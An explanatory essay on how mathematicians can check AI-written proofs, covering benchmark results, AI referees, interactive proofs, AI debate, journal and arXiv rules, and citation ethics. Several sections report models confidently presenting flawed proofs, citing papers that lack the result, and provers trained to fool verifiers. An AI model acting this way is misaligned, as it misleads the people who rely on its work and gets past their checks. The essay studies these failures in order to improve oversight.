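The papers with Lean proofs give some reason to trust the others, since the same model wrote them all. But the formalized papers are not a random sample. OpenAI may have failed to formalize a paper because Mathlib lacked the definitions, or because the argument had a gap. The prose-only papers are therefore probably less reliable than the formalized ones were before anyone checked them.

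### What experts found when they graded AI proofs

The best controlled evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems they have solved but not published. The systems can't look up the answers, and the mathematicians know that each problem has a fairly short solution.

The project began in February 2026 with ten problems. The organizers explained in *First Proof* (2026) that a human expert had to assess the answers because no program could. According to the technology news site The Sociable, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two held up. OpenAI also tried an in-house model, with help from mathematicians, and thought six of its proofs were probably right. Other mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that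 correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the organizers' next test, which was much stricter. They collected ten new problems, each with a human solution of at most eight pages. They first tried several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of the problems. The organizers then ran four stronger systems themselves, so that nobody could help. These were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three "harnesses" from university teams, which are programs that call public models many times and combine the answers. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions under code names. Two or three specialists read each solution and rated it as a journal would.

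For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On a problem about random differential equations, one system found a correct argument that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made real progress on a problem in metric geometry.

The referees' reports are more useful than the scores to someone reading an AI-written paper. The systems often worked out the routine parts carefully and hurried past the hardest step. Sometimes they wrote that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that didn't contain the result. Readers can therefore infer very little about the rest of a proof from careful routine work, and should start with the hardest step and look up the references it depends on.

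First Proof published a third test on 14 October 2026, with five systems and ten more problems. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a wrong solution could now score below zero, while a blank page or an honest partial result scored zero. This penalizes a system for wasting a referee's time. The survey warns against pooling this test with the June test to get a single success rate, because the problems and the scoring both changed. A passing proof could still contain small, easily corrected errors.

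### Open problems are harder

First Proof problems have known answers. A system's proofs of open problems will be wrong more often, because an open problem may be false as stated or far too hard for the system.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind used a research system based on its Gemini model to attempt 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open. An AI verifier rejected all but 212 of the answers. Mathematicians graded those and could give a clear verdict on 200. Of these, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered a version of the question that Erdős could not have meant. *From Solvers to Research* notes that eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, so five of the system's solutions seemed to be new.

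About two thirds of the proofs that the AI verifier accepted were therefore wrong. The test is a year old, and newer models solve much harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a trial on 68 open Erdős problems, chosen in advance because a human solution would merit a paper in a good journal. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem, and an answer counted only if it included a formal proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

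GPT-6 Astra and the model behind the October release are far more capable than the system Google DeepMind tested, but they still fail at most open problems. How much a reader doubts a prose proof should depend partly on what the model does when it fails. A failure does no harm if the model reports that it is stuck, but if it writes a confident proof anyway, somebody has to catch the mistake.

### Why a good grader can pass many wrong proofs

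Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes proofs for 4,000 open problems and 300 of them are correct. A grader passes every correct proof and 5% of the other 3,700. It therefore passes 300 correct proofs and 185 incorrect ones, so 38% of the proofs it passes are incorrect.

The grader is right about more than 95% of the 4,000 proofs, but a reader who sees only the accepted ones will find that more than a third of them are wrong. The result depends heavily on how many of the proofs were right to begin with:

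| Correct proofs among the 4,000 | Wrong proofs that the grader passes | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 194 | 62% |
| 300 | 185 | 38% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5% |

AGMAI was right to ask for the number of failures, because a reader who knows only the grader's accuracy can't work out how far to trust the proofs it accepts.

The example doesn't give the error rate of the October release, because OpenAI hasn't said how many wrong proofs its model wrote or how the company filtered them out. The grader's 5% is invented too, and some AI graders may do better.

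### AI referees

There aren't enough specialists to read everything, so developers increasingly use models as referees. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron model generated many candidate proofs, and AI verifiers chose one for each of the six problems. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two separate AI evaluations gave credit to the proofs for problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave those two proofs one point out of seven each and the other four full marks.

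Searching through many candidates makes an AI referee less reliable than it looks in an ordinary test. If a referee accepts 5% of wrong proofs and the system shows it 60 different wrong proofs of the same theorem, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 95%, assuming its mistakes are unrelated, and the system then submits an accepted proof. A company that reports "our verifier accepted this proof" should therefore say how many proofs the verifier rejected first.

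Other researchers are trying to make AI referees more useful by giving them a narrower task. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two methods on 59 invalid and 35 valid First Proof solutions. In one method, a model votes 15 times on whether to reject the whole solution. In the other, a model proposes a specific error and then votes 15 times on whether it is substantial. A proposed error gives a human expert something specific to examine, perhaps for ten minutes, whereas a vote that the proof "looks right" saves the expert no work. A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-6 Astra, not a person, decided which proposed errors were real.

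*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a halfway stage between prose and Lean, in which a model rewrites a proof as separate blocks for other models to check. The researchers tested this method on 16 solutions from First Proof's June test. Referees had found 24 errors in 13 of them and none in the other three. The researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof website so that the models couldn't look up the referees' reports. The benchmark can measure how many known errors an AI referee finds, but three correct proofs are too few to show how often it rejects good ones.

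Benchmarks that mark only the final answer are a poor substitute for checking proofs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on the 2026 AIME, an American school competition with numerical answers. On *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a set of research-level problems in theoretical computer science that require proofs, they scored 18.1% and 4.5%, even after ten rounds in which one model proposed a proof and another criticized it. Stronger models have since replaced both, but a correct final answer can still come with a faulty argument.

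### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that a checker doesn't always need to be as capable as the prover. Suppose a powerful computer multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices) A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test:

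1. Make a column r of 1,000 zeros and ones by tossing a coin for each entry.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat with new coin tosses.

Each round takes at most three million multiplications. For a small example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover claims that the last number is 51. There are four possible coin tosses:

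| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

A correct matrix always passes, and a wrong matrix of any size passes each round with probability at most 1/2. This is because, if an entry of C is wrong, changing the coin toss for its column from 0 to 1 while keeping the other tosses fixed changes the gap between the two answers in that row by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values of the toss. The probability that a wrong matrix passes 20 rounds is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

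The randomness helps because it mixes the whole matrix into each test. If the checker recalculated 20 randomly chosen entries of C instead, it would miss a single wrong entry among the million 49,999 times out of 50,000.

### Questioning a prover

Freivalds's prover only supplies an answer. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined in 1985, the checker also asks the prover questions that it can't predict. The map-colouring procedure for zero-knowledge proofs is an example.

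A 1990 method by Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff, Carsten Lund and Noam Nisan shows how powerful this can be. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, each either 0 or 1. The prover claims to know the total of the formula's values over all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, which no computer could add up one by one. The prover and the verifier both do arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the numbers stay small.

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the other 99, and sends the result as a short polynomial in that one variable.
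2. The checker confirms that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The checker picks a random number for the first variable. The prover now has to justify the polynomial's value there, which is a claim of the same kind with 99 variables.
4. After 100 rounds no variables are left, and the checker evaluates the original formula once.

If the claimed total is false, the prover has to send a false polynomial to pass the second step. Two different polynomials of degree 3 can agree at no more than three points, so if the checker picks at random from a billion numbers, the prover will almost certainly have to defend another false claim in the next round, and the final calculation exposes it. For a formula of degree 3 in each variable, the total chance that a false claim passes is at most 300 in a billion. Later in 1990, Adi Shamir extended the method to every problem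 that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Probabilistically checkable proofs require no conversation between prover and checker. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues finished proving that any formal proof can be rewritten, at moderately greater length, so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. A correct proof always passes. If the statement has no proof of the allowed length, anything the prover writes fails at least half the time, and repeating the check reduces the risk of accepting it, as in Freivalds's test. The rewriting works because it spreads any mistake over a large part of the text.

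### Why the guarantees don't carry over to prose

A mistake in an ordinary paper can be confined to a single step. If one of a paper's 1,000 steps is wrong, a referee who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

These methods also require a claim with an exact meaning and a last step that the checker can calculate with certainty. A matrix product has both. In a prose proof, the last step may be a sentence like "the general case follows by a standard argument", which two specialists could read differently. To turn the paper into a probabilistically checkable proof, somebody would first have to formalize it, and then the kernel could check it directly.

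The methods could still help with formal proofs that are too big for most people to recheck. A laboratory with large computers could run the kernel and publish a short certificate that the run succeeded. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built such a system for Lean, called zkPi, but it could handle only a minority of Mathlib's theorems.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed adapting interactive proofs to questions in ordinary language. In their proposal, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person who knows less than either judges the debate.

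Suppose one system defends a proof with a million steps and another challenges it. The defender divides the proof into ten parts and states what each part establishes. The challenger chooses one part to dispute, and the defender divides that part into ten. After six rounds the dispute is about a single step, which the judge can check. If both systems play perfectly, the judge reaches the right verdict by checking only that step.

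The weak point of debate is its assumption that the critic can find the bad part. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described "obfuscated arguments", in which the conclusion is false but neither side can say where the mistake is. Simpson faced this problem in 1998, when he had a counterexample to Voevodsky and Kapranov's theorem but couldn't find the error in their proof. In a debate he would have had to pick a part to challenge at random, and he would probably have lost even though he was right.

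Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read, while two models that had read them argued for different answers. The human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But these debaters could quote the story, and the judges mainly lacked information. In the same year Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, with weaker models as judges. Where the judge could already see everything relevant, debate did not reliably do better than letting the judge answer alone. Referees are usually in that situation, since they have the whole proof but can't easily tell whether it works.

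### Training a model to write checkable proofs

Developers can also use a checker during training. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on school-level word problems, rewarding it only for right answers. People with limited time then made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions as they had before the training. The researchers next trained three models together: a small verifier, a "helpful" prover rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover rewarded for wrong solutions that fooled it. The verifier became harder to fool, and people found the helpful prover's solutions easier to judge.

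The Chinese company DeepSeek used a related method for competition proofs in 2025. Its verifier could easily cheat by giving a bad proof the right low score but inventing the flaws, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. By that model's own scoring, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. DeepSeek's prover later scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

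These are good results on problems with known answers. Research proofs are longer, and far fewer graded examples exist to train a verifier on. A prover trained against an AI referee may also learn to write the kind of wrong proof that the referee misses, as the sneaky prover was deliberately trained to do. If OpenAI or another company trained a model this way, approval from the company's internal referee would be weak evidence that a proof is correct, and outsiders should use a different referee.

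### When a prose result becomes usable

A result is usable when other mathematicians can rely on it in their own proofs without adding a warning. The surest way to make an important theorem usable is to formalize its proof. Without a formal proof, we can use the invented numbers to roughly estimate how much reading is enough. The grader passed 485 proofs, of which 185 were wrong. Suppose a specialist reads all 485, passes every correct one and misses the error in one out of ten wrong ones. About 19 wrong proofs are left among 319, or 6%. If a second specialist does equally well and makes unrelated mistakes, about two are left among 302, or less than 1%.

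Two careful readers are therefore a reasonable minimum. Each should work through the hardest step separately and be able to explain it without the manuscript, because AI-written proofs tend to be thin there. They should also confirm that the paper answers the question people meant, since 50 of the technically correct Erdős answers did not. The same checks apply to every new paper that the proof relies on. The readers should put their names to what they checked, so that others know whom to ask.

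An AI referee's objection is very useful if a person can confirm it. Its approval is much less useful, though it can help a specialist decide which papers to read first. Approval is more useful when the referee comes from a different company than the prover and has a published error rate on research proofs.

Some results need less than this. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results. If a counterexample is a finite object, such as a particular network, a short program may be able to confirm it, whatever the quality of the paper. For a long proof, readers can have the one lemma they doubt formalized and check the rest themselves, much as Taylor does with his own papers.

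Mathematicians can use an unchecked result openly as an assumption, as they did for decades with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who needs the October answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions can write "if the manuscript is correct" and go on working, but should keep that condition until specialists have been through all three papers.

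## Who decides what is published, and when others may build on it

Journals have traditionally found specialists to read new proofs closely. Their editors now also have to decide how to handle papers in which an AI model supplied some or all of the argument.

### What journals require

Leading journals accept papers containing AI-produced mathematics if a person submits them and discloses what the AI did. The Annals of Mathematics' *Submission Guidelines* require an AI use declaration with every manuscript. If a model contributed an idea or a proof, the authors should "describe that idea or proof and specify its location in the paper". Authors must be human and take full responsibility for the paper's correctness and citations.

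AGMAI treats understanding one's own proof as a basic norm of scholarship, but the *Annals* does not explicitly require it. An author might therefore take responsibility for a theorem because Lean had checked it, without being able to explain the argument. To rule this out, the mathematicians who met at Harvard in October recommend in their report, Harvard CMSA, that authors who haven't divided up their roles should collectively understand a paper in detail. They add that no formal or AI-based check replaces the authors' responsibility for it.

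The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires authors to declare any AI they used to generate ideas or to construct or verify proofs. Its rules for referees are much stricter. It is "misconduct to upload a manuscript for review to an AI tool", and referees may use AI only to polish the wording of a finished report and must tell the editor if they do. The American Mathematical Society's rule is older and less specific. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a February 2023 statement that covers AI used for writing, images and data but doesn't mention proofs.

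The London rule protects unpublished work and ensures that a person judges it, but it is poorly suited to very large formal proofs. Sutherland used Claude Code to run his checks on the Riemann proof, which was already public. A referee who did the same with a submitted Lean project would probably break the rule, although running Lean itself would be fine.

Many authors seem to be checking their papers with AI before submitting them. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich, reports on a search for counterexamples to the claims in arXiv papers. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Among 137 papers from August and September, the figure was 1.46%, which is only two papers, compared with the eight or so that the older rate would have predicted.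 The share with no counterexample at all rose from 36% to 61%, which is harder to attribute to chance. Gehrunger's colleagues say that they now run drafts through a model before posting them, which is a plausible explanation, though the two groups of papers may also differ in other ways.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

Most mathematicians post their papers on arXiv long before a journal accepts them. arXiv's volunteer moderators don't referee these papers, but they do check that each one is serious research in the right category. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

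On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month, with no more than three in progress at once. Boboris explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators stepped in only when somebody far exceeded it. The new limit is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its procedures and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

Submissions rose anyway, reaching a record 42,152 in October, about 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have had some effect, because October is often a busier month. But it can't stop growth that comes from more people each posting one or two papers. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting, as the astronomy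 blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that arXiv has made the pace of science depend on how much time its moderators have. The limit applies regardless of quality, so someone with three good papers has to hold one back. For most mathematicians, though, a month's delay to a third paper matters much less than keeping the service usable.

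The limit would restrict an AI company far more. Under the limit, one person would have needed just over 30 years to submit all 722 manuscripts in the October release.

### New places for AI results

Some mathematicians are therefore building separate sites. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) introduced one where people can examine, discuss and correct AI-generated results, work out who contributed what, and eventually validate the results. He doesn't think the existing publication system was designed for a theorem that emerges after hundreds or thousands of prompts.

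Another site, oai-math-revised, deals only with the October release and was announced on Tao's blog on 24 October. Torres (2026), in *No. 031*, a newsletter on AI in science, describes it as a public repository where mathematicians annotate and rewrite the manuscripts in their own specialties, adding missing citations and clarifying proofs. Torres also reports that the Simons Foundation has started a $15 million programme to help mathematicians adapt to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are paying part of the cost, so they are helping to fund the workshops that set standards for their own tools.

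These sites meet part of AGMAI's request for repositories that no laboratory controls. Their main weakness is that they assign nobody to read the manuscripts. A journal editor asks a chosen specialist to read a paper, but a dull manuscript on an open site may go unread indefinitely if nobody volunteers.

### What a journal adds once a machine has checked the proof

Michael Goldman, a research director at the CNRS, France's national research agency, thinks mathematicians can manage without journals. In *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (2026), he recalls that colleagues were calling the publishing system deeply flawed long before AI became the main topic of conversation, and he cites a 2011 post by Gowers on new models of publishing.

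If Lean has already checked a proof, a journal no longer needs referees to look for invalid steps. They still have several other jobs to do, and for AI-written papers some of those jobs have become harder:

- **Matching the paper to the code.** A referee who knows the subject could notice when the Lean code proves something other than the main theorem, as it does in some of the October papers.
- **Checking for earlier work.** A kernel can't tell whether somebody has already solved the problem, as had happened with several of the Erdős problems that Google DeepMind's system answered.
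- **Demanding a better explanation.** An editor can refuse to publish a correct theorem until its author has made the argument readable. Nobody had that power over OpenAI in October.
- **Choosing what deserves attention.** No reader can keep up with 40,000 new papers a month across the sciences.

None of this requires a conventional journal. *Discrete Analysis*, which Gowers helped to launch in 2016, has editors and referees but links to papers on arXiv instead of storing them. A similar journal for machine-checked results could publish a certificate of correctness on the first day and add the referees' opinions later. Goldman is right that mathematicians could do without much of what publishers sell, but somebody still has to do the refereeing, which AI has made the scarcest part of publishing.

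Journals could also save their referees time by requiring a Lean proof with every AI-written paper. For now this would be unfair to authors in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions.

### The conditions for a Millennium Prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem. Its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to meet four conditions, which do not include a machine check.

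| Condition | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| A "qualifying outlet" has published the solution | OpenAI posted a paper and Lean code itself | Alpöge posted Lean code and a short note |
| Two years have passed since then | The period starts only with that publication | The same |
| The solution has "general acceptance in the global mathematics community" | For Clay to decide | For Clay to decide |
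| It answers the official question | OpenAI says it proves two of the four official statements, C and D | It proves the version that was already in Mathlib |

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics journal with a worldwide reputation. The institute can relax this requirement if experts advise that a published solution is "likely to be correct", which they could hardly deny of a proof that several kernels have accepted. The rules do not allow a similar exception to the two-year wait. Even if a qualifying outlet had published the Riemann proof in early December 2026, Clay could not have awarded the prize before December 2028 without changing its rules.

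The Navier–Stokes paper names OpenAI as its author, according to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026). The *Annals* accepts only human authors, so somebody would have to put their own name to the paper before submitting it there. OpenAI has said that it doesn't intend to claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, though nobody can claim it directly, because Clay refuses submissions and watches the literature instead.

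To judge general acceptance, the Clay Mathematics Institute may consider articles and books by independent researchers, conferences, and other awards, which are signs that people are coming to understand a result. The rules, which date from 2018, never mention understanding, but Clay now interprets them as if they did. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and looked ahead to "the required state of rigorous human understanding". It added that the principles behind the rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

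In November, however, mathematicians accepted the Riemann hypothesis before anyone could explain why it was true. A supporter of the first position could reasonably say that the third condition is already met. Clay has sole discretion and has evidently chosen a standard closer to the third position's.

The wait once also guarded against errors. Mathematicians found the gap in Wiles's proof within months of his announcement, which would have embarrassed a foundation that had already paid him. Lean has removed nearly all of that risk. The institute can still use the two years to find out whether a solution depends on earlier insights by other people, who can share the prize under its rules. Grigori Perelman's solution of the Poincaré conjecture went online in 2002 and won the prize in 2010, as Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026) recounts. In the meantime, other mathematicians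 wrote complete accounts of his argument, which he never submitted to a journal. The delay did not harm mathematics, because anyone convinced by the proof could already use the theorem.

### Theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann proof has made hundreds of conditional theorems unconditional, and a test for prime numbers shows what that means in practice. Gary Miller published the test in 1976. To find out whether an odd number n is prime:

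1. Write n − 1 as 2ˢ × d, where d is odd.
2. Choose a smaller number a, and find the remainder when aᵈ is divided by n.
3. Square the remainder up to s − 1 times, dividing by n and keeping the new remainder each time.
4. The number n passes if the first remainder is 1, or if any of the remainders is n − 1.

A prime passes for every choice of a, but a number that isn't prime can also pass for some choices. For example, 2047 is 23 × 89, but it passes when a is 2. It fails when a is 3, which shows that it isn't prime.

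To be certain that a number is prime, people needed to know how many values of a to try. In 1990 Eric Bach assumed the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a larger family of functions, and proved that if n isn't prime, it fails for some a no larger than 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 100-digit number, that means trying about 106,000 values, which a computer can do quickly. But passing every trial proved a number prime only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true.

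Alpöge's release also proves the generalized hypothesis for the functions that Bach needed, as Yates mentions in outline. The warning can now go. Nobody has to rewrite Miller's test or Bach's argument, because neither depends on how the hypothesis was proved. (Since 2002 there has been another fast test that assumes nothing, so the proof of the hypothesis makes Miller's test certain but doesn't give people their first certain test.)

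No one has read the proof of the hypothesis, but several kernels have accepted it, which makes it the best-checked part of this chain. Most of the conditional papers have had only ordinary refereeing. If one of them contains a mistake, its theorem is no safer than it was before the hypothesis was proved.

Authors also have to check that the new proof covers the version of the hypothesis they assumed. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, conditionally, that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p takes as long as possible to repeat. (The expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, which repeats after six digits, the most possible for 7.) Hooley assumed the hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dedekind zeta functions. A proof that covers only Bach's functions doesn't make his theorem unconditional.

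### When people need the method

Bach's argument requires only that the hypothesis be true, so anyone can use the hypothesis this way to derive new theorems without understanding its proof. A mathematician who wants to prove something similar about Hooley's functions needs to understand the Riemann proof well enough to see which steps would still work. In early December, nobody could yet explain the hardest part of that proof, the upper bound on certain sums over the primes.

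Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem was useful for both its result and its method. He proved that a large class of elliptic curves has a property called modularity. Kenneth Ribet had already shown that this would imply Fermat's Last Theorem, so the final deduction needed only Wiles's result, not the details of his proof. In 2001 Christophe Breuil, Brian Conrad, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor extended modularity to every elliptic curve with rational coefficients. They had to know Wiles's argument very well, because they needed to replace the parts that failed for the remaining curves.

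A model might now be able to adapt an argument without anyone understanding it. Two people have already extended OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication in Lean. If adapting arguments this way becomes routine, lack of understanding will hold back new theorems less than it does today, though people will still need access to a good enough model.

### A published proof that most experts don't accept

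Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture is almost the reverse of the Riemann case. The conjecture concerns whole numbers a, b and c with no common factor, where a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but not always. In 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. Roughly, the conjecture is that c can exceed this product by a wide margin in only finitely many cases.

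The four papers Mochizuki posted in 2012 run to about 500 pages and use a theory of his own. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with him. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, doesn't follow from what comes before it. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory by treating different copies of the same object as identical. Neither side persuaded the other. In 2021 a refereed journal published the papers. Mochizuki was its chief editor but took no part in handling them.

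The abc conjecture isn't a Millennium Problem. If it were, Mochizuki could have pointed to a refereed publication and more than two years of examination, but not to general acceptance. By contrast, mathematicians accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis although no journal had published it. In both cases, they were asking whether anyone could find a bad step. Checking the Riemann proof in Lean settled that question, but two respected specialists say they found a bad step in the abc proof, and Mochizuki says they didn't.

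A Lean proof of the disputed corollary would largely end the argument, provided both sides agreed that the formal statement matched the corollary. A failed attempt would show much less, since the theory might simply be hard to formalize.

### The dispute over formal libraries

Theorems in a shared library such as Mathlib are reused more directly than theorems in journals, because other people's code calls them. Companies and research groups now want to formalize all of mathematics. Seven experts in formalization, several of whom maintain Mathlib, warned about the pace in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 16 October 2026). They share the goal and expect AI to do much of the work, though they mention close colleagues who oppose any use of AI for this. They fear that a rushed effort will waste money, discourage good research and "set the field back decades".

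Their main evidence is what happened to earlier code. After Math Inc. formalized sphere-packing results with AI, the people already working on the 8-dimensional case tried to clean up its code, but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with plenty of help from AI. Buzzard likewise plans to continue his own formalization of a modern proof of Fermat, even though Claude has produced 13 million lines. They write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." Hardly anyone doubted these theorems, so the code was worth having only if people could use it for something else.

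Definitions are a large part of the problem. A prime whole number can be defined as one that can't be split into smaller factors, or as one that can't divide a product without dividing one of the factors. These definitions agree for whole numbers but not in every number system. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Here 2 can't be split, but it divides the second product without dividing either factor. If a library started with the wrong definition, thousands of theorems might depend on that definition before anyone tried to use them in the larger number system.

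The Mathematics Autoformalization Project and Tau Ceti, the library that AI systems write and review, are pressing ahead. The first argument for doing so is speed. While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom's agents wrote more code every two days than Mathlib's contributors have written since 2017. Human reviewers can't keep up. If Axiom had waited for Mathlib to define all the sporadic groups, the classification would not yet be machine-checked.

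Bad code may also be easier to repair than the seven experts' examples suggest. The compact version of the Riemann proof appeared within five days and cut more than 99% of the code. If AI can rewrite a proof that thoroughly, it may also be able to replace a poor definition and fix everything that depends on it. But the rewrite didn't change Mathlib's definitions, so it doesn't show that AI can choose good ones.

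The seven experts argue convincingly that code nobody can reuse adds little, but less convincingly that it does lasting damage, since poor code can be left unused. The danger is greater if funders decide that the job is finished and stop paying for careful work, or if later libraries are built on definitions that no specialist has read. Mathematicians could reduce both risks by keeping an archive separate from the library, as Isabelle's users have done with the Archive of Formal Proofs since 2004. Fast-moving projects could put everything in the archive, and specialists could move the parts worth sharing into the library. Harvard CMSA similarly recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable libraries.

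### Citing, publishing and adding to a library

People need different things from a proof depending on how they want to use it. The table gives a suggested minimum for a result with a Lean proof.

| | To cite the theorem | To publish a paper proving it | To add it to a shared library |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kernel has accepted the proof | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody has compared the formal statement with the intended theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes, including every new definition |
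| The authors can explain the argument | No | Yes | Only how the code is organized |
| Somebody has searched for earlier work | No | Yes | Enough to avoid duplicating the library |
| The definitions work in general settings | No | No | Yes |
| Somebody will maintain it | No | No | Yes |

A number theorist can cite the Riemann hypothesis now, preferably naming the exact release of the code. A full paper on the proof should wait until its authors can explain the ceiling. The original code is nearly seven times as long as the whole of Mathlib, so the library could hardly include it. Mathlib's reviewers could consider the 76,000-line version, which would lengthen the library by about 3%, but they might prefer to wait for a simpler argument and let people import the proof from outside the library until then.

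The formal version of the classification of finite simple groups isn't ready to cite, because its definitions still need checking. In the meantime, people can keep citing the human proof.

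## Citation and plagiarism when a model reuses other people's ideas

Mathematicians expect anyone who publishes a proof to say which of its ideas came from earlier papers. A company that publishes a model's proof may not know which ones did. The model's training data probably included much of the literature, but the model keeps no record of which paper an idea came from. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't identify its sources either, because Lean checks only whether the proof is valid.

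### What counts as plagiarism

The US government's policy on research misconduct defines plagiarism as "the appropriation of another person's ideas, processes, results, or words without giving appropriate credit", and the European code for research integrity defines it similarly. Both definitions cover ideas as well as wording, which matters in mathematics because the valuable part of a paper is often an idea that anyone could rephrase.

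Under the American policy, plagiarism is misconduct only if somebody commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Those words are hard to apply to a model, but people decide whether to release its work, so they are answerable for what they knew and what they checked. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) likewise think that mathematics papers should always have human authors, because only people can take responsibility for a proof and its citations. They make this argument in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Google DeepMind's study of the Erdős problems.

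Copied text is the simplest case. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Whoever publishes such a passage as new owes a correction, even if they didn't know where it came from. Their intent affects only whether they also committed misconduct.

A publisher may also present a known result as new. If the earlier proof is in an obscure paper, this is usually an honest mistake that a citation can fix. The mistake is harder to excuse if the publisher announced a breakthrough without searching for earlier proofs.

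Sometimes a theorem is new, but an important step in its proof comes from somebody else's work. Readers can easily miss the borrowed idea because it doesn't appear in the theorem's statement. Here too, the publisher must cite the source, whether or not the borrowing was intentional.

Independent rediscovery is not plagiarism. When two people have the same idea separately, the later one normally cites the earlier paper after learning about it. That person can honestly say they hadn't seen the paper before, but a laboratory can seldom say with any confidence that its model had not been exposed to it.

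Sometimes neither the model nor its user takes responsibility for the claim that a result is new. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) describes how this happens. A model usually avoids claiming a discovery. When the user asks whether a result is new, the model replies that it searched and didn't find it, and the user then announces the result as new. Mossel calls this "automated plagiarism" because the misattribution comes from the way models generate text, not from anyone's intention. The user is still responsible, because one failed search by the model that wrote the proof is weak evidence that the idea is new.

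### The ten "unsolved" Erdős problems

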